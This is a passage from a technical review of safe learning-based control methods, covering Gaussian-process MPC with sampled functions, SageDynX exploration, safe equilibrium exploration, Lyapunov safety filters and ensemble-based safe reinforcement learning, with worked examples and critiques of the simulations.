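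Hewing and colleagues used this procedure in 2019 as the reference for judging faster approximations. The computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of steps, and Scampicchio and colleagues warn that sampling becomes especially demanding over long horizons.

The optimizer tries many plans and must evaluate the same sampled function at different points each time. Prajapat and colleagues therefore kept the values drawn for earlier candidate plans. They also drew the function's slopes, which the optimizer uses to improve the plan. Once the optimizer converges, each predicted path is an exact simulation of one sampled function. All the functions share a single input sequence, and the plan must satisfy the constraints for every function.

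One experiment compared three prediction methods on a simulated pendulum, with no prior model, 45 data points and a plan of 31 steps. Simulations of 200,000 sampled functions served as the reference. Cautious MPC predicted a range that was much too small and SafeMPC one that was much too large, while the range from just 20 sampled functions was close to the reference. In a second simulation, a car controlled using 20 sampled functions overtook other vehicles safely. Planning used two optimizer iterations per control step and took 64 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than the 60 milliseconds between steps. A single iteration took 32 milliseconds with 20 functions and 111 milliseconds with 80.

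The range of 20 sampled paths lies inside the true range, so it errs on the unsafe side. If θ and the 20 samples are drawn independently from the same distribution, θ is the largest or smallest of the 21 values with probability 2/21, so it lies outside the sampled range about one time in ten. The 2024 guarantee for sampling held only as the number of samples grew without limit.

### How many samples are enough

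Suppose the planner samples θ uniformly between −1 and 1 and needs at least one sample within 0.05 of the true value. In the worst case the true value is 1, and each sample has a 2.5% chance of being close enough, between 0.95 and 1. The chance that all N samples miss is 0.975^N, which falls below 5% at N = 119. With two unknown numbers of this kind the planner would need about 4,800 samples, and with three about 192,000.

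A function has infinitely many degrees of freedom, which might seem to make the number infinite. It remains finite because a smooth kernel leaves most of them almost no room to vary. In *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, Prajapat, Köhler, Lahr, Krause and Zeilinger (May 2025) proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, at least one sampled function lies within ε of g everywhere if

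N ≥ log(δ/2) / log(1 − exp(−(C + φ(ε))))

The expression exp(−(C + φ(ε))) is a lower bound on the chance that a single sample is close enough. If the noise has a known limit, δ replaces δ/2. For δ = 0.05, the general formula gives these numbers:

| Exponent C + φ(ε) | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 26 |
| 5 | about 550 |
| 10 | about 81,000 |
| 15 | about 12 million |
| 20 | about 1.8 billion |

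High confidence is cheap by comparison. With bounded noise, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 only triples the number.

The term φ(ε) sets the probability that a random function stays in a narrow band. Before any data, a function drawn from the GP stays between −ε and ε everywhere with probability exp(−φ(ε)). After the GP is conditioned on data, a sample stays within ε of the mean μ everywhere with at least this probability.

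The term C accounts for the distance between μ and the true function. Samples gather around μ, but the guarantee needs one near g. Moving the centre of the band from μ to g reduces the probability by at most a factor of exp(−½‖g − μ‖²), where the norm belongs to the kernel after the data. Since g is unknown, the theorem uses an upper bound on the exponent:

C = ½ (B² − ‖μ‖² + 2β Σ|αᵢ|σ(zᵢ) + (β²/λ) Σσ²(zᵢ))

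Here B is the norm bound, β the confidence multiplier, λ the noise variance in the regression and αᵢ the weight of each measurement in the mean. All of these are known once the engineer chooses B and the noise limit.

Noise can make C large. In the earlier GP example, suppose B = 1, the noise standard deviation is 0.1, and there is one measurement of 0.5 at z = 0. Without data, C is 0.5. After the measurement, the general formula gives 10.5, because it allows the true value at z = 0 to be 4.4 noise standard deviations from the mean, and few samples are that far from it. If the engineer knows that the noise never exceeds 0.1, the version for bounded noise gives a C of 1.0, which cuts the number of samples by a factor of more than 10,000.

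The tolerance ε matters even more with a rough kernel. For a Matérn kernel of smoothness ν and a function with d inputs, the bound on φ grows like (1/ε)^(d/ν). With five inputs and smoothness 5/2, halving ε quadruples the bound. If C is negligible, an exponent of 5 becomes 20, and the number of samples required rises from about 550 to 1.8 billion. With the squared-exponential kernel, φ grows much more slowly, like a power of log(1/ε).

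This guarantee allows g to be a fixed function, as it is for a particular machine, provided that the norm of g is at most B. The guarantees that Tokmak and co-authors derived from sampled functions instead require g to behave like a random draw.

### From samples to a plan that remains feasible

A sample within ε of g still predicts slightly wrong states, so Prajapat and colleagues put a tube around each simulated path. If w is a limit on the noise in the machine's response and L a Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics, the tube's radius after k steps is

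(ε + w)(1 + L + ... + L^(k−1))

The formula also contains a factor for how strongly g acts on the state, and this factor is 1 here. In the example with θ, let ε be 0.05 and w be zero. The tubes then end at ±0.10, compared with ±2 for SafeMPC-style sets. The calculation still goes step by step, but it propagates only the small remaining error.

The reachable set is the union of all the tubes. With probability at least 1 − δ, it contains the real state at every step. Since nobody knows which sample is close to the true dynamics, a plan has to keep every tube within the constraints and end in a terminal set, where a fixed input keeps all the sampled systems safe.

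This is not yet enough for recursive feasibility. If a sample's prediction for the last step was far off, its next path would start far from the state it predicted, and the rest of the old plan might then violate a constraint for that sample. The controller therefore removes samples whose predictions differ too much from the measured state. Suppose that θ is 0.32 and two of the samples are 0.30 and 0.90. After the input +1, the real state is 0.32. The first sample's prediction is off by 0.02, which is within the tolerance of 0.05, but the second's is off by 0.58, so the controller removes the second sample.

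The full test also looks ahead. The controller simulates the rest of the old plan from the newly measured state with each sample and compares the result with that sample's old prediction. It removes the sample if the gap i steps ahead exceeds

cᵢ = Lⁱ(ε + w) + 2ε(1 + L + ... + L^(i−1))

A sample within ε of g can never exceed this limit, so the test never removes it.

The method tightens the constraints by the sum of these gaps. With L = 1, no noise and ε = 0.05, the margins for the first three steps are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.45. At the next control step, the second state of the old plan becomes the first of the new one, and its margin drops from 0.20 to 0.05. This leaves room for the prediction to have shifted by up to 0.15, so the old plan, with the terminal input appended, is still valid for every remaining sample. If the sampled functions also have a Lipschitz constant of 1, margins of 0.05,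 0.10 and 0.15 are enough.

So if a plan exists at the start, then with joint probability at least 1 − δ, a plan exists at every later step and the real system satisfies its constraints, whereas SafeMPC could guarantee only a fallback. Under further conditions on the cost and the terminal set, the state also converges to a region around the target, and this region shrinks as ε and the noise limit decrease.

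If the controller removes all its samples, then either none was within ε of g, or L or the noise limit was wrong. This is a useful check on coverage, but it works only after the machine has moved. The method also learns little while running, because new data remove functions without adding better ones. The controller has to keep the same functions throughout a run, so it must store more and more drawn values.

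### A lane change and a pendulum

The car comparison used a simulated evasive lane change of 51 steps, or about three seconds. The car's response to heading and steering was unknown, and the GP had 45 noise-free data points. Prajapat and colleagues planned one input sequence with the true dynamics and compared the reachable sets that each method predicted for it.

The experiments used 200, 20,000 and 20 million sampled functions, with δ = 0.01. The ε for each number was calculated from the theorem, so using fewer samples widened the tubes but left the confidence unchanged. With enough samples, the set was tight enough to fit within the track limits. Beyond a certain number, further samples reduced ε only slightly. SafeMPC's ellipsoids were already extremely large after 14 steps, and for longer plans they were too large to compute.

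Part of this success comes from a feedback rule and a weighted distance that brought L down to 1.0016. With this L, the tube's radius after 51 steps is 53 times the one-step error. With L = 1.2, it would be about 55,000 times the one-step error, and no realistic number of samples could make up for that.

In the second test, the controller itself ran on a simulated pendulum. The pendulum started 57° from upright, and the controller had to balance it without exceeding a speed limit. With ε = 0.002 and δ = 0.001, the formula required 70 samples, and the controller satisfied all the constraints using that number. Seventy samples correspond to an exponent of only 2.4, and an exponent five units higher would have required over 10,000.

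The figure of 70 depends on an estimate of φ. The researchers drew functions from the GP after conditioning it on the data and counted how many stayed within ε of its mean. The proof permits this estimate, which is tighter than using φ from before the data, but the theorem does not account for the estimate's error. The researchers also derived the feedback rule and L from the slopes of sampled functions, but the theorem needs an L that is valid for the true dynamics. Computing time was also an obstacle, because one optimizer iteration took 105 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card and the pendulum needed a new input every 15 milliseconds.

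The number of sampled functions given by the theorem is sufficient, but fewer may be enough. In the 2024 simulation, Prajapat and colleagues drove the car safely with only 20 functions, but they had no guarantee for a finite number of samples.

### Updating the model while the machine runs

Dubied, Lahr and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models*, kept step-by-step propagation and used feedback to stop the sets from growing. Before operation, they compute a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance between states under which a suitable feedback rule brings any two trajectories together at a known rate ρ. The tube around the nominal plan then needs only one number, its size r, instead of a matrix for each ellipsoid. In continuous time, r changes at the rate

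−(ρ − L_G) r + G_M βσ + E_M

where L_G limits how strongly the unknown function can push trajectories apart, G_M converts the model's error bound into the chosen distance, and E_M covers outside disturbances such as wind. For example, with ρ = 1 per second, L_G = 0.2, an error term of 0.05 and no wind, a tube that starts at zero never exceeds 0.0625. If L_G is 1, it grows by 0.05 every second without limit. The method still lets the error differ from moment to moment, but when the feedback is strong enough this does little damage.

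The second part of the method solves a problem that SafeMPC has when a model update shifts the error bounds. In the earlier example, the GP's bounds on g were first 0 to 0.10 and then 0.06 to 0.14. Dubied and colleagues keep both models and use the overlap, 0.06 to 0.10, which never widens as data arrive.

The nominal model must also stay available because the old plan relied on it, so the optimizer may use any weighted combination of the old and new means. It could keep the old mean of 0.05, from which g differs by at most 0.05, or combine 0.05 and 0.10 into 0.08 and reduce the largest possible error to 0.02. Because the old choice is always allowed, learning cannot make the planning problem infeasible. With a chosen joint probability, the controller always has a plan, satisfies its constraints and brings the nominal state to the target. As in SafeMDP, however, one interval that misses g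 remains in the overlap and can make all later bounds wrong.

Dubied and colleagues simulated a quadrotor flying over a hill in a vertical plane, where the ground's effect on the air beneath the rotors produced an unknown force. Over the 7.5-second plan, SafeMPC's predicted sets diverged after about one second, while the new tube stayed bounded. The adaptive version reached the terminal set 6% faster than the same controller without updates and had a 9% lower cost. These gains are modest, and each optimizer iteration took 89 milliseconds instead of 51. Only one iteration fits into the 150 milliseconds between control steps, but the simulation allowed up to 50 iterations.

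The method works only if a contraction metric exists and can be computed, which may not be the case for some nonlinear systems. The theorem also requires bounds on the slopes of g. In the simulation, the researchers took these bounds from the true function.

### Faster regression with a valid error bound

GP calculations take up much of the computing time in all these methods, and no one has proved a β for the inducing points used to speed up the miniature race cars' calculations. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (Jagdt, Menn and colleagues, 2026) develops a faster approximation with an error bound that holds simultaneously for all points and all amounts of data.

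A kernel that depends only on the distance and direction between two points is a weighted mixture of sine and cosine waves. The method keeps the frequencies with the largest weights from a fixed grid and fits one coefficient for each wave. Regression with M waves then replaces the full GP. The number of operations is proportional to M² instead of N² for adding a measurement, and to M instead of N for a prediction, where N is now the number of measurements. The savings are large when there are many more measurements than waves.

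The retained waves cannot represent every function that the kernel allows. If Pg is the part of g that they can represent, the new bound is

|g − μ| ≤ |g − Pg| + βσ

with an extra term in β for the effect of the missing part on the data. For the squared-exponential kernel, the researchers give an explicit limit on |g − Pg|, which shrinks as they add waves. The fixed grid makes this calculation possible. According to Jagdt and colleagues, popular methods that pick frequencies at random or tune them to the data have no such bound on the final prediction.

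They used SafeMPC with the approximation to explore a simulated pendulum. It gathered about as much information as it did with the full GP. The computing time hardly depended on the number of initial measurements, whereas with the full GP it rose with the data, so the approximation was faster for large data sets. The test was easy in that the prior model's mass was wrong by less than 1%.

The grid will be a problem for larger machines. If the method keeps all frequencies within ten grid steps of zero, it needs 21 waves for one input, 317 for two and 4,169 for three. For a quadrotor with twelve state components and four control inputs, it would need about 2 × 10¹⁵. The method also leaves SafeMPC's propagation unchanged, so it makes the ellipsoids faster to calculate but no smaller.

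### The norm bound B

All three guarantees still need B, and the simulations obtained the key constants in ways that are doubtful or unavailable on a real machine.

| Method | Where B enters | Other main requirements | In the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled functions | C, and so the number of samples | L, noise limit, terminal set | φ and L estimated from sampled functions |
| Robust adaptive MPC | β | Contraction metric, slope and disturbance limits, terminal set | β simply set to 3 |
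| Trigonometric features in SafeMPC | β and the limit on \|g − Pg\| | Lipschitz constants, backup controller, safe set | B set to 20, from noise-free samples of the model error |

Of the three methods, sampling is the most sensitive to a cautiously large B. Doubling B at most roughly doubles the error bound in the other two, but in the sampling theorem B appears squared in an exponent. If B is 20 and the norm of the GP's mean is 19, these values add 19.5 to C and multiply the number of samples by about 300 million. If B is too small, however, the engineer may draw too few functions to have one near the true dynamics.

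## SageDynX, which learns the dynamics as far as safety allows

SafeMPC can stay safe by never leaving its safe set, but then it learns very little. Earlier methods guaranteed exploration only under assumptions that few real machines meet: SafeMDP required knowing where every move would lead, and the Lyapunov method required being able to measure any chosen safe state. In *Safe Guaranteed Dynamics Exploration with Probabilistic Models*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) drop both assumptions. Their controller learns unknown dynamics in a single run without resets. They prove that after a finite time it has learned everything it safely can, up to a tolerance. A second algorithm, SageDynX, learns only as much as a task requires.

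### What counts as exploring enough

The controller plans with policies that start in a safe set, satisfy the constraints for a fixed number of steps, and end in the safe set. As its model improves, it can certify more of these policies. It has explored enough when it can certify every policy that the real machine could follow while satisfying all the constraints with a margin of at least ε. It may add a few steps at the start of a policy to reach the right starting state within the safe set.

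This definition does not require an accurate model everywhere. The model can remain wrong about states that no safe policy visits.

The definition also leaves out some safe policies. For example, a motorcycle approaching a ditch can safely stop before it or jump it at high speed, but at any speed in between it lands in the ditch. A learner that starts slowly and gradually increases its speed cannot reach the jump without trying unsafe speeds. The guarantee therefore covers only connected policies, meaning those that the controller can reach from an already certified policy through a continuous series of safe ones.

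### Three sets of policies

The model set contains every dynamics function that has stayed within the error bounds of the Gaussian process (GP) after all updates so far, so it can only shrink. Prajapat and colleagues use it to define two sets of policies that enclose the truly safe ones:

- Pessimistic policies are safe for every function in the model set.
- True policies are safe for the real dynamics.
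- Optimistic policies are safe for at least one function in the model set.

This example again uses the system x(t+1) = x(t) + θu(t), with a true θ of 0.4 and data that place θ between 0.2 and 0.6. The state must satisfy x ≤ 1. Starting from x = 0, the controller applies an input u, which moves the state to θu, and then −u, which returns it to 0 for any θ.

| Policies | Condition | Largest permitted u |
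|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.6u ≤ 1 | 1.67 |
| True | 0.4u ≤ 1 | 2.5 |
| Optimistic | 0.2u ≤ 1 | 5 |

With the same safety margins for all three, the sets always satisfy

pessimistic ⊆ true ⊆ optimistic

and both halves of the proof need coverage. Take a policy that is safe for every function in the model set. By coverage, the true dynamics are one of these functions, so the policy is safe on the real machine. Now take a policy that is safe on the real machine. By coverage again, the model set contains a function for which this policy is safe, namely the true one, so the policy is optimistic.

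If coverage fails, the effect depends on the direction of the error. With a model set that placed θ between 0.2 and 0.35, the controller would certify inputs up to 2.86, but any input above 2.5 breaks the limit. If the model set instead covered 0.45 to 0.6, there would be no violation, but the optimistic set would end at 2.22, so the controller would rule out safe inputs between 2.22 and 2.5 and might stop exploring too early.

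### Why a missed target is still informative

In each round, the controller searches for a pessimistic policy that leads to an informative point under at least one function in the model set. A point is a state-input pair. It is informative if the distance between the GP's lower and upper bounds there, w = 2βσ, is at least a threshold ε_d. The controller applies the policy, records the transitions, updates the GP and plans again from the state it has reached in the safe set. It stops when no such policy exists.

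The real machine does not follow the function the controller plans with, so it may never reach the informative point. In the example, the controller might plan with θ = 0.6 and choose u = 1.5 to reach 0.9, but the machine reaches only 0.6. From this miss of 0.3, the controller learns that θ is 0.4 and can now certify inputs up to 2.5.

The general proof is by contradiction. Suppose that w is below some smaller number ε_c at every point on the machine's real path. The planning function and the true dynamics then nearly agree along that path, so the machine stays close to the plan. Since w changes with a slope of at most L_w, the right choice of ε_d ensures that w is still at least ε_c where the machine passes near the target, which contradicts the assumption. The controller therefore always records at least one transition with an uncertainty of ε_c or more, whether or not it reaches its target.

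For a plan of T steps, the threshold is

ε_d = ε_c + L_w (ε_c + η)(1 + (L + L_w) + ... + (L + L_w)^(T−1))

where η is the noise limit and L a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the policy. (The paper's main text omits L_w from the sum, but the proof in its appendix needs it.) Suppose L = 1, L_w = 0.5, ε_c = 0.05 and there is no noise. The target's uncertainty must then be at least 0.17 for a plan of three steps, 2.9 for ten steps and about 14,000 for 31 steps. No machine with bounded states would have a point that uncertain, so with the longest plan the algorithm would stop immediately.

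### How long exploration can take

The theorem assumes a known norm bound B for each component of the dynamics, bounded noise, and Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the policies and w. It also assumes a safe set that the system never leaves under a known policy, whichever function in the model set is the true one. Within the safe set, a controller given the true function must be able to steer the system from any state to any other in a limited time. SafeMPC did not need this last condition.

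The conclusion is joint. With probability at least 1 − δ, the machine satisfies its constraints at all times, exploration ends after finitely many rounds, and the controller can then certify every connected policy that is safe with margin ε. The number of rounds is at most the largest n for which

n / (β²γ) ≤ 8T / (ε_c² ln(1 + T/λ))

where γ is the maximum information gain and λ the noise variance.

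This n is finite if β²γ grows more slowly than n. For a Matérn kernel of smoothness 5/2, the standard analysis again does not guarantee this with five or more components. In the paper's experiments, the car has six components and the drone has eight.

The length of the plan matters more. In the numerical example, with policies whose slope is at most 1, ε has to be about 64 times ε_c for three-step plans and about 26,000 times ε_c for ten-step plans. To guarantee the same ε with ten steps as with three, the controller has to reduce ε_c enough to raise 1/ε_c² by a factor of about 170,000. Because of noise, ε also cannot be smaller than about 52 times the noise limit with three steps, however long the controller explores. An L_w of 0.5 is also low compared with the earlier GP example with one measurement, where w rises by up to 3.5 per unit of distance if β is 2.

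Prajapat and colleagues acknowledge that their bound grows exponentially with the planning horizon when L exceeds 1. They note that earlier bounds grow only polynomially but require Gaussian noise and, for linear systems, a stabilizing policy. They add that their bound is also polynomial if L is below 1, which good feedback can achieve. But the formulas contain powers of L + L_w, so this sum has to stay small.

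Some of the cost is unavoidable for any algorithm. The paper proves lower bounds on the number of samples for a simple special case in which the next state depends only on the input:

| Kernel | Samples that any algorithm needs, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Squared-exponential | (λ/ε²) (ln(B/ε))^(p/2) |
| Matérn with smoothness ν | (λ/ε²) (B/ε)^(p/ν) |

Here p is the number of state components. With six components and ν = 5/2, halving ε multiplies the Matérn bound by 21. For the squared-exponential kernel, the algorithm's own bound has the same factor 1/ε², but its logarithm has the exponent 2p instead of p/2. Prajapat and colleagues call this close to optimal. That is true of the factor 1/ε², but with six components, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the two powers of the logarithm differ by a factor of about 900,000.

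### Stopping when more learning could gain little

Few tasks require knowledge of every safe policy. SageDynX therefore compares two estimates of the reward over the planning horizon.

The optimistic estimate is the highest reward achievable by choosing any function in the model set and a policy that is safe for that function. Because the model set covers the true dynamics, no policy that is safe for the true dynamics can earn more. The pessimistic estimate uses only policies that are safe for every function in the set. It is their reward under the GP's mean minus the largest loss that model error could cause. The real reward is therefore at least this high, apart from a small loss in reaching the policy's starting state.

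If the optimistic estimate is 100 and the pessimistic one 97, further exploration could raise the reward by about 3 at most. SageDynX stops exploring once the gap is no more than a multiple of ε, even if the model is still uncertain in places that don't matter for the task.

Until then, it looks for a pessimistic policy that leads to an informative point and also helps with the task, for example by staying near the optimistic path. It follows the policy until it has recorded a sufficiently informative transition, then updates the GP and plans again from its current state. The old plan still provides a way back to the safe set, but the controller returns only when it can find no informative point from its current state or has finished exploring.

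In SageDynX, unlike in SafeMPC, a model update cannot invalidate the return path, because every function in the new model set was already in the old one.

The proof for SageDynX also assumes that the dynamics inside the safe set are already known to within ε_c for every permitted input. An engineer can probably achieve this accuracy in a small region where the machine is easy to test, but the exploration theorem does not guarantee it.

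SageDynX guarantees safety for all time, but near-optimal reward only over the planning horizon. A race car could gain time over the next 31 steps by entering a bend too fast to take the following one well. Returning to the safe set at the end of the plan prevents a crash, but the car may still lose time over the full lap.

### A drone and a car in simulation

Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX on two simulated vehicles. A drone with six state components and two inputs had to follow a heart-shaped path in a vertical plane under an aerodynamic disturbance, and a car with four state components and two inputs had to follow an elliptical track. The researchers ran each experiment with 10 random seeds and measured regret, the accumulated distance from the position of a controller that knew the true dynamics.

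One baseline used only the initial data. The other explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before it began to follow the path. SageDynX had about a tenth of the regret of either baseline in both tasks. It deviated from the best path at first to collect data and then followed it closely. Computing one control sequence for the car took 32 milliseconds on average, and the car needed a new input every 60 milliseconds. The paper reports no constraint violations.

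The comparison supports learning during the task rather than before it, but the factor of ten depends partly on the second baseline's fixed exploration period, during which it did not try to follow the path. A shorter period might have narrowed the gap. The drone's initial data also came from a grid over the whole permitted range of states and inputs, including extreme ones that would be unsafe to try on a real drone with an unknown model.

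The simulations are weaker evidence for the safety theorem, because the implementation differed from it in several ways:

| | Theorem | Drone and car simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Plans must be safe for | every function in the model set | 15 sampled functions |
| Allowance for functions not sampled | needed if samples replace the model set | none |
| Plans consist of | policies that can react to the state | fixed input sequences, replanned every one or two steps |
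| Model | GP with a known norm bound B | 21 basis functions for the drone, 9 for the car |

According to the earlier theorem on sampled functions, 15 samples are enough for 95% confidence only if the exponent C + φ(ε) is at most 1.5, and even then the constraints have to be tightened. The researchers left out the tightening and chose the number of samples so that the predicted range was good enough and the constraints held. Choosing the number this way does no harm in a simulator, but on a real machine, an engineer would discover that it was too small when the machine violated a constraint.

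The paper also acknowledges that its worst-case noise limit may be too cautious, and that replacing it with a stochastic method would weaken the safety guarantee.

### Where enlarging the safe zone ends

SageDynX explores until no safe plan leads to anything informative. Yang and colleagues study the same end point for dynamics without noise. For each state x and input u, their model gives a set F(x, u) of possible next states, which must include the true one. A feasible zone is a set of state-input pairs whose states satisfy the constraints. For every state that could follow a pair in the zone, at least one input must form another pair in the zone, so a controller can stay in the zone forever.

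A larger zone provides more data, more data make the model more precise, and a more precise model permits a larger zone. Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between two steps:

1. Find the largest feasible zone under the current model. For each pair, the algorithm calculates how soon the worst possible next states could force a violation. The pairs from which they never can make up the zone.
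2. Measure the true next state for every pair in the zone. Then remove every possible next state outside the zone that contradicts these measurements and the assumed Lipschitz constant.

The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less precise, so on a finite grid the process ends after finitely many rounds, at what Yang and colleagues call an equilibrium. The zone is then the largest that the model permits, and the model is the most precise that data from the zone permit. The second step is computationally intractable to perform exactly, so the algorithm compares pairs two at a time. This keeps some next states that an exact method would remove, which makes the algorithm more cautious but not less safe.

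They tested SEE on three simulated systems and compared the final zone with the largest one possible under the true dynamics:

| System | Rounds | Share of the largest possible zone |
|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (position and velocity) | 8 | 100% |
| Pendulum | 14 | 52% |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 10 | 96% |

No run violated a constraint. This follows from the set-up, since the researchers placed each initial set of possible next states around the true next state and used a Lipschitz constant at least as large as the true one. For the first two systems, they also gave the algorithm the exact dynamics near the target. Without this information, SEE found only 0.04% of the double integrator's zone.

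Even a slight overestimate of the Lipschitz constant can make the equilibrium very small. The double integrator's true constant is 1.73. With an assumed constant of 1.9, SEE still found the whole zone, but with 2.0 it found about 1%. The coarse grid is probably part of the reason. Neighbouring pairs are one unit apart, so with a constant of 2, a measurement only places the neighbour's next state within two units of the measured one, and the initial model was already that precise. In a continuous space, a controller can try a policy that differs from a certified one by an arbitrarily small amount. The proof for SageDynX uses such policies to show that exploration does not stall in this way.

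SEE also assumes that the experimenter can start the system in any state, and it measures every pair in the zone. The unicycle's grid has almost 36,000 pairs, and the computing time can grow with the cube of that number. Yang and colleagues suggest using neural networks for larger systems, but the proofs would not automatically carry over.

SageDynX also gives a condition for a controller to stay safe when its predictions don't cover the true dynamics: the worst predicted state must always be at least as dangerous as the real one. This may explain why controllers with poor error bounds often stay safe, but nobody can check the condition without knowing the true dynamics.

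### Starting from a linear model

Process engineers often have a linear model of a plant that is accurate near its normal operating point. Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, start from such a model and learn the rest. They write the dynamics as

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + g(x)

where A and B are known matrices for which a stabilizing linear controller exists, and a GP learns g. The linear controller comes with a quadratic Lyapunov function V, which serves as the energy.

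At each step, the method picks the input closest to the linear controller's proposal that satisfies

∇V·(Ax + Bu + μ(x)) + βσ(x)‖∇V‖ + αV(x) ≤ s

The left side is the fastest possible change in energy under the GP's error bound, plus a required rate of decrease αV. The slack s is zero if possible. The method checks only the current moment, so it avoids SafeMPC's growing ellipsoids and needs little computation.

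For example, let dx/dt = u + g, V = x², α = 1 and x = 0.5, and suppose the GP gives μ = 0.1 and βσ = 0.2. The condition is u + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.25 ≤ s. If the linear controller outputs −0.5, the method changes the input to −0.55. If the machine cannot go below −0.5, the method needs a slack of 0.05. The energy would still fall, but with a slack above 0.25 it could rise. The safety theorem covers only steps without slack, and its probability applies to each step separately. To cover a whole run, the engineer has to divide the permitted risk among the steps.

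The objective also includes a bonus for uncertainty, but the bonus depends only on the current state, so it cannot affect the choice of input. In the simulations, exploration came from a separate rule that selected target states for the controller to visit.

In one simulation, of a system with two state components and a quadratic g, the controller never violated a constraint over 12 rounds of exploration, and the certified region grew by 28%. In the first three rounds, the GP's nominal 95% intervals contained the true value at only 37% of the test points. The safety condition's bounds, with β = 2.54, were 1.3 times as wide, but they probably also missed g at many points. The theorem's main assumption therefore seems to have failed in those rounds, although the controller stayed safe. From the fourth round on, the intervals contained the true value at every test point.

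The second simulation had three connected water tanks whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. With the safety condition, the levels stayed within these limits for five rounds of exploration, or about 2,000 seconds. Without it, the level in one tank fell to 44.8%, a violation of only 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that this was not a hard test of safety. The choice of kernel mattered more. For the second tank, the 95% intervals contained 54% of the test values with a squared-exponential kernel and 99.9% with a rough Matérn kernel.

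Tonini and colleagues acknowledge that underestimated uncertainty can make the certified region too large. They recommend checking coverage regularly on data kept out of the training set and increasing σ if fewer than 95% of the values fall within the intervals. Such a check would have detected the 37% in the first simulation. But the controller can collect test data only where it has already been, and the next violation is more likely just outside the area it has visited.

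## Neural-network models with ensemble or conformal error bounds

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at ETH Zurich with a remote-controlled race car that needed a new command 60 times a second. The car's motors and the cameras that tracked it responded with delays, so the latest state was not enough to predict the next one. The model therefore used a window of recent states and inputs, 45 numbers in total. It started from 25,000 recorded transitions.

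An exact Gaussian process (GP) is a poor fit for this task. It would have to store a matrix with 625 million entries and use all of it to calculate each σ. Standard kernels also generalize badly with so many inputs. If two points differ by half a length scale in every input, the squared-exponential kernel gives them a correlation of 0.78 with two inputs and 0.004 with 45.

Neural networks work better on such problems, and even on camera images. A network's prediction time depends on its size, not on the amount of training data. But the joint GP bounds rely on formulas for μ and σ that come from a fixed kernel, and on a limit B on the norm of g in that kernel's space. A trained network has no such kernel or σ, so none of the proved values of β applies to it, and coverage has to be established another way.

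### Disagreement among networks

The standard deviation of predictions across an ensemble of networks can replace σ. The networks are trained on the same data but start from different random weights. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and usually spread out elsewhere.

The networks in an ensemble share data, structure and training method, so their predictions may be close together even where they are wrong. The range of predictions from a small ensemble can also be too narrow, as with a small set of sampled functions. Even if the true dynamics behaved just like a sixth network, the true value of a single output would lie outside the range of five networks' predictions one time in three.

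### One policy that is safe under every sampled model

For safety, Vignola and colleagues require the expected total cost of an episode to stay within a budget d, rather than limiting the state. Each step has a cost, such as the energy lost in a collision. This requirement allows rare disasters. With a budget of 15, a policy could meet it with zero cost in 99 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 1,500 in the other.

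They prove their guarantee for GPs and then carry the algorithm over to ensembles. The GP version works as follows:

1. Draw M functions from the GP before any data arrive.
2. After each episode, clip every sampled function to the GP's error bounds, so that it never leaves them.
3. Among the policies whose expected cost is at most d − Δ under every sampled function, choose the one with the highest predicted reward. The policy must also pass through states with a minimum total uncertainty.
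4. Run the policy for one episode and add the data to the GP.

The uncertainty requirement in the third step replaces the usual exploration bonus, which engineers have to weigh against the reward. It has no effect if the most rewarding policy is already informative enough. If no safe policy meets it, the algorithm stops exploring and returns the best safe policy.

The safety proof needs one sampled function within ζ of the true dynamics, which the theorem on sampled functions provides if M is large enough. Clipping cannot move that function away from the truth, provided that the GP's bounds cover the truth. The margin Δ then allows for the remaining difference:

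Δ = ζ √p T² C / σ_w

where p is the number of state components, T the number of steps, C the highest cost of a single step and σ_w the standard deviation of the noise in the machine's response. The noise is useful here. If two models' predictions differ by much less than σ_w, the noise makes their next states almost indistinguishable, so their expected costs are similar too. As a result, the margin grows with T² instead of exponentially, and the proof of safety needs no Lipschitz constant for the dynamics.

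The margin is still hard to keep small. With p = 4, T = 100, C = 1 and σ_w = 0.1, it equals 200,000ζ, so it is below 1 only if some sample is within 0.000005 of the true dynamics everywhere. The number of samples also rises steeply with p, which multiplies the exponent in the formula for M. If 21 samples are enough for one component at 95% confidence, seven such components need 3.6 million.

Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in all episodes together. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, a known norm bound B, and an initial policy that is safe for every function within the prior error bounds. The near-optimal reward result also requires a limit on how fast the information gain grows. For a Matérn kernel, the smoothness must exceed the number of states and inputs combined.

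### From 30 sampled functions to five networks

In simulation, the GP version used 30 sampled functions to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. It met the cost limit in every episode, while a version that checked the constraint only under the GP's mean broke the limit on both tasks. Thirty samples satisfy the theorem's conditions at 95% confidence only if the total exponent is at most 2.35, which is unlikely for a cart and pole. The main experiments also drew a new error at each time step instead of following one function throughout, so the theorem did not cover them.

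A separate comparison on the same two tasks included the version from the theorem. Neither that version nor the step-by-step version broke a limit in five runs per task. A third version, which drew new functions after every episode, broke the limit of 1.5 on the cart task. The published averages imply that this happened in one of its five runs, and that the worst test exceeded the limit by 0.127.

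For the race car, five neural networks replace the sampled functions. The algorithm predicts costs separately under each network and penalizes the policy if any of the five predictions exceeds the budget. Vignola and colleagues call this version a heuristic that "does not inherit the GP theorems", because no theorem guarantees that at least one of the networks is close to the true dynamics.

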